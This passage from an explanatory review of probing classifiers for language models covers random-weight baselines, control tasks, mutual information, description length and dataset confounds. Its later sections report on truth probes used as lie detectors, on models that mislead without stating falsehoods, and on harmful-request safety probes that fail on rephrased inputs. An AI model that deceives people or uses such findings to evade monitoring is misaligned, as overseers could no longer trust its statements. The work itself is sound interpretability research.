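| Reproducing the sentence | 92.1 / 89.6 / 81.1 | 83.7 / 77.9 / 68.7 |
| Translation | 96.0 / 94.8 / 92.9 | 92.2 / 88.9 / 81.2 |
| Predicting words in both directions | 96.6 / 95.7 / 94.0 | 92.6 / 89.6 / 83.0 |

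When the probe is trained on all the part-of-speech labels, the untrained network scores within three points of the best of the trained networks, and higher than the one trained to reproduce its input. With 1 percent of the labels, the untrained network's score falls by 19 points, to below that of a lookup table, while the score of the network trained to predict words falls by less than three points.

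A probe can predict tags from the states of a recurrent network with random weights because random weights don't erase the input. Each state is a scrambled record of the recent words, and different contexts almost always give different vectors. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of labels memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. A probe on random word vectors with no context scored 90.2 percent on parts of speech, about the same as the lookup table, so it must have memorised which tag goes with each vector.

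To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained another classifier to identify a neighbouring word from a single hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. It was more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training had made the neighbours harder to identify and the tags easier to predict, so retaining more information about neighbouring words can't explain why trained networks score higher on tagging. Zhang and Bowman concluded that trained networks represent syntactic categories. Their evidence supports this as an explanation of the gap between trained and untrained networks, which is about three points on parts of speech when the probe has all the labels, but it explains little about how the probe achieves the other 94 points.

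The baseline also affects how to interpret differences between layers. Belinkov and colleagues found that layer 1 had an advantage over layer 2 in translation encoders. The untrained LSTM shows the same advantage, with part-of-speech scores of 93.7 percent for layer 1 and 90.5 percent for layer 2, so at least some of it can come from the architecture.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on an untrained network shows how well it can score without any trained representations, but not how much the probe itself contributes to its score on a trained network. To measure that contribution, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising.

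In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019), Hewitt and Liang start from a real task, such as assigning one of 45 parts of speech to each word in the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed news text. To create a control task, they give every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, choosing common tags more often so that the overall proportions stay similar. The word keeps this tag wherever it occurs. If "dog" is assigned the preposition tag, it counts as a preposition in every training and test sentence. They then train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

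The original model can't have learned the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up after it was trained. To score well, the probe has to learn to identify each word from its hidden state and output that word's tag. The probe can do no better than chance on words that weren't in its training sentences, so the best possible score is the share of test words that were, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

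Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors, with these results for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, state first reduced to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random tags. The gain on the real task may therefore come from the probe's greater ability to memorise. The same concern applies to many earlier studies whose probes had a hidden layer, including that of Belinkov and colleagues in 2017. Linear probes memorise too, since their 71.2 percent accuracy on the random tags is far above what guessing could achieve with 45 tags.

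Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, switches off random parts of it during training, but this did not solve the problem. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the probe with one hidden layer scored 97.5 on the real task and 93.4 on the control task, so its selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags.

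The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the corpus treats it as part of a singular name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the larger probe detects signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a name, then combines them into a distinction that the original model may not make. But the larger probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", so its extra capacity sometimes helped.

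The case for linear probes is weaker in syntax. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict each word's parent in the dependency tree. Their control task randomly assigned each word to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, multiplies the two words' states through a learned matrix. It found 89.0 percent of the parents with a selectivity of 6.6. (The article's text gives 16.7, but its results list that figure for the version with dropout.) Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy to 92.3 percent but lowered selectivity to −0.7, meaning the probe was slightly better at the control task than at real syntax. Even after the researchers tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate one had hidden layers, so they inferred that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about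 syntax trees.

### Selectivity and layers

Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's word vectors. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then selectivity.

| Hidden states | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 |
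| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 |

Layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three, even though the larger probe is slightly less accurate on it than on a network with random weights. Accuracy alone could suggest that layer 2 holds no information about parts of speech beyond what is in the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on layer 1 score higher because word identity is easier to recover there. Hewitt adds in his blog post that the results are consistent with this hypothesis but don't confirm it.

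That caution is justified. Control accuracy measures how much a probe *can* memorise, which need not be how much it memorised on the real task. The linear probe's selectivity rises from layer 1 to layer 2 only because its accuracy on the control task falls by 6.0 points, from 71.2 to 65.2. Its accuracy on the real task also falls, by 0.6 points. A layer could therefore gain selectivity by making words harder to identify, without representing parts of speech any better. Word identity is also legitimate evidence about a word's part of speech, since most words have one usual tag.

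Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of words better than properties of sentences. The same words appear in training and test data, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it. Few sentences appear in both, so memorising a random label for each training sentence would not help the probe label the test sentences.

### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the advice to prefer simple probes. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the hidden states contain about a label, and information theory already has a measure for this. Let T be a word's label and R its hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who has the hidden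 state. The difference is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Computing H(T | R) would require the true probability p of each label given each hidden state, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own estimate, q, of these probabilities. Its expected loss on new examples, the cross-entropy, is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where KL is the average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, so the probe's loss is never less than H(T | R), and H(T) − H_q(T | R) is never more than the true mutual information.

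Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common, so specifying the label takes one bit. If a linear probe has an average loss of 0.4 bits, the hidden states contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If a larger probe has a loss of 0.1 bits, they contain at least 0.9. Both figures are lower bounds on the same quantity, so the higher one is the better estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe one can find, however complex. They also reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between hidden states that encode linguistic structure and a probe that has just learned the task, arguing that a probe can learn the task only if the states contain the information.

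Their argument also has a consequence that is awkward for probing in general. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone. By a standard result, the data-processing inequality, no function of some data can hold more information about a label than the data do. If S is the sentence, then

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two words in different contexts. If computers stored numbers with unlimited precision, such a match would have probability zero, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Under this assumption, one could in principle work out the sentence from its hidden states, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

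This proof doesn't depend on training. An untrained network that gives every context its own vector retains all the information in the sentence, and so does a good cipher. An encoder can't add information about grammar, so high probe accuracy can't show that it has. An encoder can only help by putting the information into a more useful form.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, the control function. It is a function c that deliberately discards part of the hidden state, and the gain is the amount of information lost:

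G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues use a control function that reduces the hidden state to the identity of the word. The gain is then the information about the label that the rest of the sentence provides beyond the word itself. In "love is blind", for example, the context shows that "love" is a noun. They regard the gain as a fact about how much context matters to the task, not a discovery about BERT.

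They estimated the gain in eleven languages, including Basque, Tamil and Urdu. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five. For dependency labels, BERT gave more information than the control in every language they analysed, but at most 12 percent more. They concluded that parts of speech are rather uninformative to probe, because most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech.

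In theory, the gain can't be negative, because the control is a function of the hidden state and so can't contain more information than the state. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than the estimate for the control. Probe errors explain this, since the estimated gain equals the true gain plus the control probe's divergence minus the BERT probe's divergence. In those six languages, the probe on BERT must have missed at least as much information as the context adds. Although the researchers were looking for the best possible probe, their estimates partly measured how easily the probes could learn from the available data.

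Pimentel and colleagues thought control functions were a better criterion than control tasks, but Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that the two are almost equivalent in theory and in experiments. Although a control task changes the labels and a control function changes the input, both use word identity as the point of comparison. The choice between them therefore matters less than the dispute suggests. The disagreement about the purpose of probing remains, because neither control settles whether a property that only a very large probe can extract should count as encoded.

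### Ease of extraction and description length

Given the theorem, one encoding can be better than another mainly in how easily a probe can extract a property from it. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that ease of extraction needs a formal definition. Choosing a linear probe in effect defines a property informally as easy to extract if a weighted sum of coordinates is enough to recover it. Zhang and Bowman's use of smaller training sets suggests another definition, that a property is easy to extract if the probe needs few examples.

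Belinkov describes two attempts to avoid a fixed choice of probe. In a second paper from 2020, Pimentel and colleagues asked researchers to report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity for a range of probes. Cao, Sanh and Rush followed this approach in 2021 with a probe that learns which of the original model's weights to switch off, and it achieved a better trade-off than an ordinary non-linear probe.

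Voita and Titov (2020) instead combined the probe's performance and its complexity into one number, the description length. Imagine two people who both have the hidden states of n words. One of them also has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With the method called the online code, the sender transmits the first t_1 labels without any help from a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K classes. Both people then train the same probe on these examples. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block of labels, and a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. When the block has arrived, both people retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and they continue in this way until the end:

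L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i Σ_j log₂ p_i(z_j | h_j)

Here the blocks end at positions t_1, t_2, …, t_S, with t_S = n. For each i from 1 to S − 1, p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. The index j runs over the next block, from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1), and z_j and h_j are the label and hidden state of word j.

In an invented case with eight labels and two classes, the sender trains the probe once, after the fourth label. The first four labels take one bit each. With the hidden states of encoder A, the probe then gives each of the last four labels a probability of 0.9, so they take −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits each and the total is about 4.6 bits. With the hidden states of encoder B, the probability is only 0.6, so these labels take about 0.74 bits each and the total is about 6.9 bits. Sending all eight labels without a probe would take 8 bits. Both probes choose the right label every time, so both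 have 100 percent accuracy, but the labels are easier to extract from encoder A.

The code length also depends on how many examples a probe needs. Suppose the sender trains the probe after the second label as well as after the fourth. If the probe on encoder A still does no better than chance on labels three and four, those labels take one bit each and the total remains 4.6 bits. With a third encoder, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 from the third label on. The total would then be 2 + 6 × 0.15, or about 2.9 bits, although the probes for the two encoders are equally good by the end.

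The online code length is the sum of a probe's losses on new labels as its training set grows. Zhang and Bowman's scores with 1, 10 and 100 percent of the training data are three points on that learning curve. Their untrained LSTM would have a long code, because its probe predicts poorly until it has seen a great many labels. Voita and Titov also applied description length to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and according to Belinkov it revealed differences in probe complexity.

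Pimentel and colleagues' theorem still partly applies to description length. As the dataset grows, the average code length per label approaches the cross-entropy of the fully trained probe. If that probe can learn the true probabilities, the average approaches H(T | R), which is the same for every encoder that preserves the sentence. The encoders then differ in how many extra bits are needed to learn those probabilities. Description length also depends on the type of probe and the size of the dataset, so two description lengths are comparable only if both are the same.

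### Untrained models in 2026

Probes on large transformers still need the untrained baseline. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to Pythia-6.9B, an open language model whose developers released versions from throughout its training, including one from before the first step. One task was to identify who receives an object. For the prompt "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the answer is "Jane". A probe on the untrained model predicted whether the answer was the first or second name with 0.928 accuracy, where chance is 0.5.

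The probe could not have done this from the choice of words, because He and colleagues included two versions of every prompt, with the same words but the roles exchanged. The untrained model's hidden states must therefore have contained information about word order. Shuffling the labels at random, a more common control, would have missed the problem. Accuracy with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56, which shows that the probe wasn't fitting noise, but not that the model had learned anything.

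The table compares the untrained and fully trained versions of the model on eight tasks. The first row gives 0.92 because He and colleagues used a slightly different linear probe here.

| Task | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Whether a stated comparison is true | 0.89 | 0.99 |
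| Number of the subject, simple sentences | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Number of the subject, varied nouns and phrases | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Number of the subject, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Number of the subject, "The author that the senators admire" | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The trained scores are nearly identical but not equally informative. Training raised accuracy on the subject's number in simple sentences by 40 points, and on the recipient by only 8. For the comparisons, He and colleagues suspect that the probe learned a value for each number from its token. No pair of numbers appeared in both the training and the test data, but the individual numbers did. A probe that had learned that 84 is large and 12 is small could compare the two by itself. He and colleagues therefore don't treat these scores as evidence that the model encodes which number is greater.

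### Why random features allow linear readout

Hewitt and Liang's results encouraged the use of linear probes because these probes memorise less. But the Pythia result came from a linear probe, so even linear probes need an untrained baseline. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, but their experiments use a simulation and vision models, not language models.

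Their proposition concerns a network f with random weights and d outputs. As d grows, the products of its outputs for pairs of inputs approach a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Suppose that the property z belongs to the family of functions that this kernel can express. Then for any margin of error ε, however small, there is a size of d beyond which some matrix W almost certainly satisfies

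E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

With enough random features, a linear map can recover the property even though the network has learned nothing about it. The proposition does not give the number of features that a property such as verb tense would need. It also shows only that a suitable linear map exists, and a probe with limited training data may fail to find it.

In the simulation, the properties were two numbers between −1 and 1. Kutluozen and colleagues passed them through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. A linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly even from an untrained network with about 100 units. The researchers then reversed the test and measured how much of the variance in the network's features could be predicted linearly from the two numbers. This revealed differences between networks that ordinary probing could not distinguish. In networks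 with 1,024 units, the two numbers predicted 99 percent of the variance when the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, 78 percent when it was trained without the penalty, and about 20 percent when it was untrained.

The researchers applied this and related tests to six pretrained vision transformers. The models showed more structure than random features would, but the properties did not dominate their representations. In one of the related tests, the researchers trained a probe on images in one visual style and used it on images in another, much as Wang and colleagues trained on damaged text and tested on BLiMP. In the simulation, very wide untrained networks did almost as well as the trained ones on this kind of test, so successful transfer does not rule out random features either.

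The reversed test sets a high standard because it requires a property to account for much of the variance in the features, whereas the claim in most probing studies is only that the information is present. A language model's hidden states hold information about many things at once, so grammatical number could have a clear direction of its own and still account for a tiny share of their variance.

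### Why transformers might be linearly readable

In the preprint *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture of a transformer forces some information into linear form. Attention passes information between tokens through linear maps, and another linear map converts the last hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens. If the model reads a feature from the state h as the weighted sum w · h, only the part of h along w matters, because any part at right angles to w adds nothing to the sum. This direction is the same for every input because the weights are fixed. "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" would then have to express the idea of France along the same direction.

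This would explain why linear probes work so often, but the theorem covers less than the title suggests. It applies only to features that a linear map can already decode in every context. Researchers run probing experiments to find out whether tense or tree depth is such a feature. A transformer's non-linear feed-forward steps could also use information in other forms.

The preprint by Saurez and colleagues describes a way to classify hidden states without labelled training examples. They used the hidden state of a word such as "France" as the direction for its class, and compared it with the states for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, they did this separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. On four datasets, the word's state was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes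 in 86 to 98 percent of the heads. Memorization of training examples by a probe can't explain this match, because they fitted no probe.

They also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting starts again at zero after 96, with a small non-linear network in place of its final linear map. The model got about 95 percent of the held-out problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20 percent. In some runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too. A model can therefore make good use of information that a linear probe mostly fails to extract. In an ordinary language model, this is most likely to matter in the middle layers, where non-linear feed-forward steps still process the hidden states afterward, so a low linear score there is only weak evidence that the information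 is missing.

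## When the probe learns something other than the property

A probe can do well on held-out examples and still predict something other than the property. This can happen when the dataset contains a confound, something that varies with the property and that the probe may learn instead. In the worked example, topic was a confound when the only training words were "key" and "dogs". The difference in means was then (3, −2), and the probe misclassified "dog" and "keys".

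Separating the two changes shows why. Making a noun plural adds (2, 0) to its hidden state, and changing the topic from keys to dogs adds (1, −2). Both changes occur together in the training data, so the difference in means is their sum, (3, −2). Along this direction, the change in number raises the score by 3 × 2 = 6 and the change in topic raises it by 3 × 1 + (−2) × (−2) = 7, so topic determines the probe's answer when the two disagree.

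Even an imperfect confound can mislead the probe. Suppose 90 percent of the plural examples are about dogs and 90 percent of the singular ones are about keys. The difference in means is (2, 0) + 0.8 × (1, −2) = (2.8, −1.6), and the threshold is 5.4. "Dog" scores 5.6 and "keys" scores 5.2, so the probe is wrong about every exception. It would still classify 90 percent of held-out words from the same source correctly. If the share is 80 percent, the probe gets all four words right.

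Logistic regression would do better on the 90 percent dataset, because a boundary can separate all four words and training penalizes boundaries that misclassify the exceptions. With only "key" and "dogs", it converges to the same boundary as the difference in means. No probe can help in that case, because nothing in the data distinguishes number from topic.

### Test words that also occur in training

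In edge probing, word identity can be a confound. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets for ten tasks and found that many test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" is labelled as an organisation in the training data, a probe can memorise that label and repeat it on the test set without using the context.

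One study trained probes on the top layer of BERT and of an untrained copy, then retested the probes on only the items that could not be solved from memory. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy in percent, first for trained BERT and then for the untrained copy. The scores on all items are calculated from the relative drops reported in the study.

| What the probe predicts | Solvable from memory | All test items | Remaining items |
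|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98 | 97 / 62 | 82 / 17 |
| Type of named entity | 71 | 93 / 51 | 88 / 36 |
| Type of phrase | 45 | 72 / 46 | 62 / 38 |
| Semantic role | 32 | 73 / 51 | 68 / 44 |
| Relation between two things | 3 | 56 / 23 | 55 / 22 |
| Whether two words are syntactically related | 68 | 69 / 66 | 64 / 63 |
| Coreference of hard pronouns | 29 | 51 / 50 | 48 / 50 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the memorisable items as having only one label in training, but their figures look too high for that. They count 97 percent of items in the Penn Treebank as memorisable, whereas Zhang and Bowman's lookup table got only about 90 percent of tags right on text from the same newspaper. The count probably includes words that had other labels in training as well as the right one.

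Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that repeated items largely explain why trained and untrained encoders had often scored alike, and that a simple probe can separate the encoders once those items are removed. They therefore questioned whether description length is necessary for large datasets. Their results support these conclusions best for parts of speech, where removing repeated items nearly doubles the gap between the encoders. For phrase types, the gap was already 26 points and does not grow. For the last two tasks in the table, the linear probe hardly separates the encoders with or without repeated items.

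The untrained network's sharp drop in accuracy on parts of speech is also partly due to the test's design, since removing every item that the probe could solve from memory was bound to hurt the probe when the network gave it little else to use. The trained network's 82 percent is more informative because it shows that the probe can tag words it did not see with that tag in training, although these cases make up only 2 percent of the original test set.

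### Probes for truth

Researchers can remove repeated words with a program, but they have no such program for truth, so truth probes are a harder case. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in simple sentences from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing 1 with a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They used ChatGPT to write the scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked.

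The probe was a network with three hidden layers, and it was always tested on a topic absent from its training data, so it could not succeed just by learning which cities are in which countries. On the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 percent for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B, two open language models. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69 percent on elements to 92 percent on cities. The same kind of probe on BERT's sentence vectors scored 54 percent, about the same as OPT's own answers when its prompt included a few labelled examples.

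Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is true. Yet nearly all the statements shared a form as well as a label, because they were short and affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are their results for the fourth layer from the top, in percent:

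| Topic left out of training | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated, after more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative statements on the tested topic and negated statements on the other topic. The probes were therefore trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on examples of negation, but they still did only a little better than chance.

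If adding "not" never changed a probe's output, the probe would be wrong on the negation of every sentence it classified correctly. With 82.1 percent accuracy on affirmative facts, it would score about 18 percent on their negations. The observed 37.3 percent is closer to chance, so negation does affect the probe's score, but not reliably in the right direction.

Azaria and Mitchell included two negated statements, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", among 14 examples outside their dataset. The probe correctly gave both a low score. But both are false, so a probe that lowered the score of every negated sentence would have looked just as accurate on these two.

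### A second direction for negated statements

Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, point out that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. Marks and Tegmark had already responded to the problem by training on statements together with their negations or opposites. Bürger and colleagues went further and described truth with two directions instead of one:

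h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here h is the statement's hidden state and μ is the average hidden state for its topic. τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true statements from false ones, but with the opposite sign when the statements are negated.

This can explain accuracy below chance. In affirmative statements, the difference in means between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P). In negated statements, it is 2(t_G − t_P). If a probe trained on the first kind scores the second kind, the average gap between true and false is proportional to

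(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe tends to call true negations false. t_P has the same role here as the topic in the example with keys and dogs. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the difference in means and only t_G remains.

The same reasoning may explain why adding negations helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. When they tested on negated facts, their training data included about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, far too few negations for t_P to cancel. Their probes were not linear, so the formula applies to them only roughly.

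Balancing a dataset with negations doesn't remove every other property that coincides with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". If people commonly believe a statement, they commonly disbelieve its negation, so common belief still coincides with truth after the negations are added. Separating the two would require false statements that most people believe and true ones that most people reject. Dataset builders can include some of these, but they can only label statements whose truth they know, and even experts may disagree on contested questions.

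### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since questioned the labels as well as the training data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods for probing truth rest on three flawed assumptions. They propose a probe with more than two classes, so that a statement can be classified as neither true nor false.

Others have tested whether a truth direction found on one task works on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites two papers whose titles state their conclusions, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* by Azizian and colleagues and *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle: Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance*. If the truth directions of two tasks are orthogonal (at right angles), moving from false to true in one task doesn't change the score from the other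 task's probe, so that probe does no better than chance on the first task.

Truth probes are also used as lie detectors, which adds another possible mismatch between label and property. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. A label for falsehood doesn't cover this kind of deception, but it does cover honest mistakes, which are false but not lies.

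*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a label that excludes honest mistakes. A reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. For each of four open models, the dataset has around 450 statements with 6 to 12 replies each. No statement occurs in both the training and the test set, and the researchers also score each probe on other types of lie. Testing on other types matters because a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction to deceive if honest replies mostly follow prompts without it.

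Asking the model has become a stronger alternative to probing since 2023. In 2025, Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not. The models achieved an average AUC of 0.82, even though they had been fine-tuned to tell some of the lies. The best method, which used a model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier, reached 0.88. These figures aren't comparable with Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy scores, but a new truth probe now needs to beat a much better baseline than theirs did.

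### What word counts can do

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier can reveal a confound before anyone tests the probe on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made this comparison for probes that distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions or questions, and the probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out requests from the same collections. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, scored between 84 and 100 percent, and usually above 95.

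The two classes came from different collections, so they differed in phrasing and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. The probes' accuracy was between 0 and 43 percent on two other collections of harmful requests, and 79 to 95 percent on an unfamiliar collection of ordinary requests. So the probes labelled most of the unfamiliar requests as harmless, whether or not they were.

Wang, Wei and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests with harmless words while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these new requests as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent, which suggests that the probes relied heavily on how the requests were phrased. The probes also relied on single words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process"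 as harmful.

The original models did much better when asked directly whether a request was harmful, with accuracies of at least 96.5 percent. So they could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probes failed because of what they had learned from their training data.

### Language proficiency

A property with several levels can be confounded in more ways. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, which teachers, examiners or other raters had placed on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The two highest levels, C1 and C2, formed a single class. The researchers tested five kinds of probe on seven text-embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters.

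They measured agreement with the ratings by the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the share of essays with level i and prediction j. E_ij is the share expected if the predictions were unrelated to the ratings. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

The first test held out a fifth of all essays, and the second held out one entire corpus at a time. A baseline used only the essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths.

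| Test essays | Probes, average | Length baseline |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar corpora | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| From a new corpus | 0.379 | 0.336 |

On new corpora, agreement fell by about 35 percent, and the probes' advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Results also became less stable, and no layer or type of probe was consistently ahead.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan concluded that the probes had learned features of particular corpora, such as language and topic, that happened to correlate with proficiency. This is plausible because only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, and only 1 of the 488 essays in one English corpus is below B1. A probe can therefore narrow down the level just by recognising the corpus. The researchers also doubt that proficiency is a single property separable from genre, register and style.

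The drop may also be partly due to differences in how the corpora assign levels. One uses the average of three raters, another ranks essays by pairwise comparison, and a third uses the level of the course that the student attended. The same essay might receive B1 in one corpus and B2 in another, so even a perfect probe for proficiency would lose accuracy. The kappa also depends on the range of levels in the test set. In a corpus where nearly everyone is at one of two levels, few large errors are expected by chance (E_ij), so the same number of mistakes gives a lower kappa than in the mixed test set. The baseline's kappa may have dropped partly for this reason, so the shrinking advantage over the baseline is better evidence than the drop from 0.587 to 0.379.

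### One direction with several apparent meanings

A researcher can also misread a direction without training a probe. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to interpret single neurons, meaning single coordinates of the hidden state, in the last layer of BERT-base by looking for a common theme among the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, and in novels they showed characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

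Two annotators looked at sets of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were drawn at random or were the ones that most activated a neuron or a random direction. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, but in only 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

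Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the hidden states. Each of the four collections occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a shared theme. That theme depends on the region as much as on the direction.

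Some directions did relate consistently to content. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections. Many directions therefore have a meaning within one dataset that they lack elsewhere.

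The study examines top-scoring sentences, while a probe is trained on labels from the whole range of scores, so the study's results don't apply directly to probes. But training a probe on one dataset can't distinguish a direction that works everywhere from one that works only in that dataset's region.

### Remedies and their limits

Minimal pairs remove everything that the two members share, but they can't remove a difference that comes with the property. Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that trains on a statement and its negation without knowing which is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, the loss is

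(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

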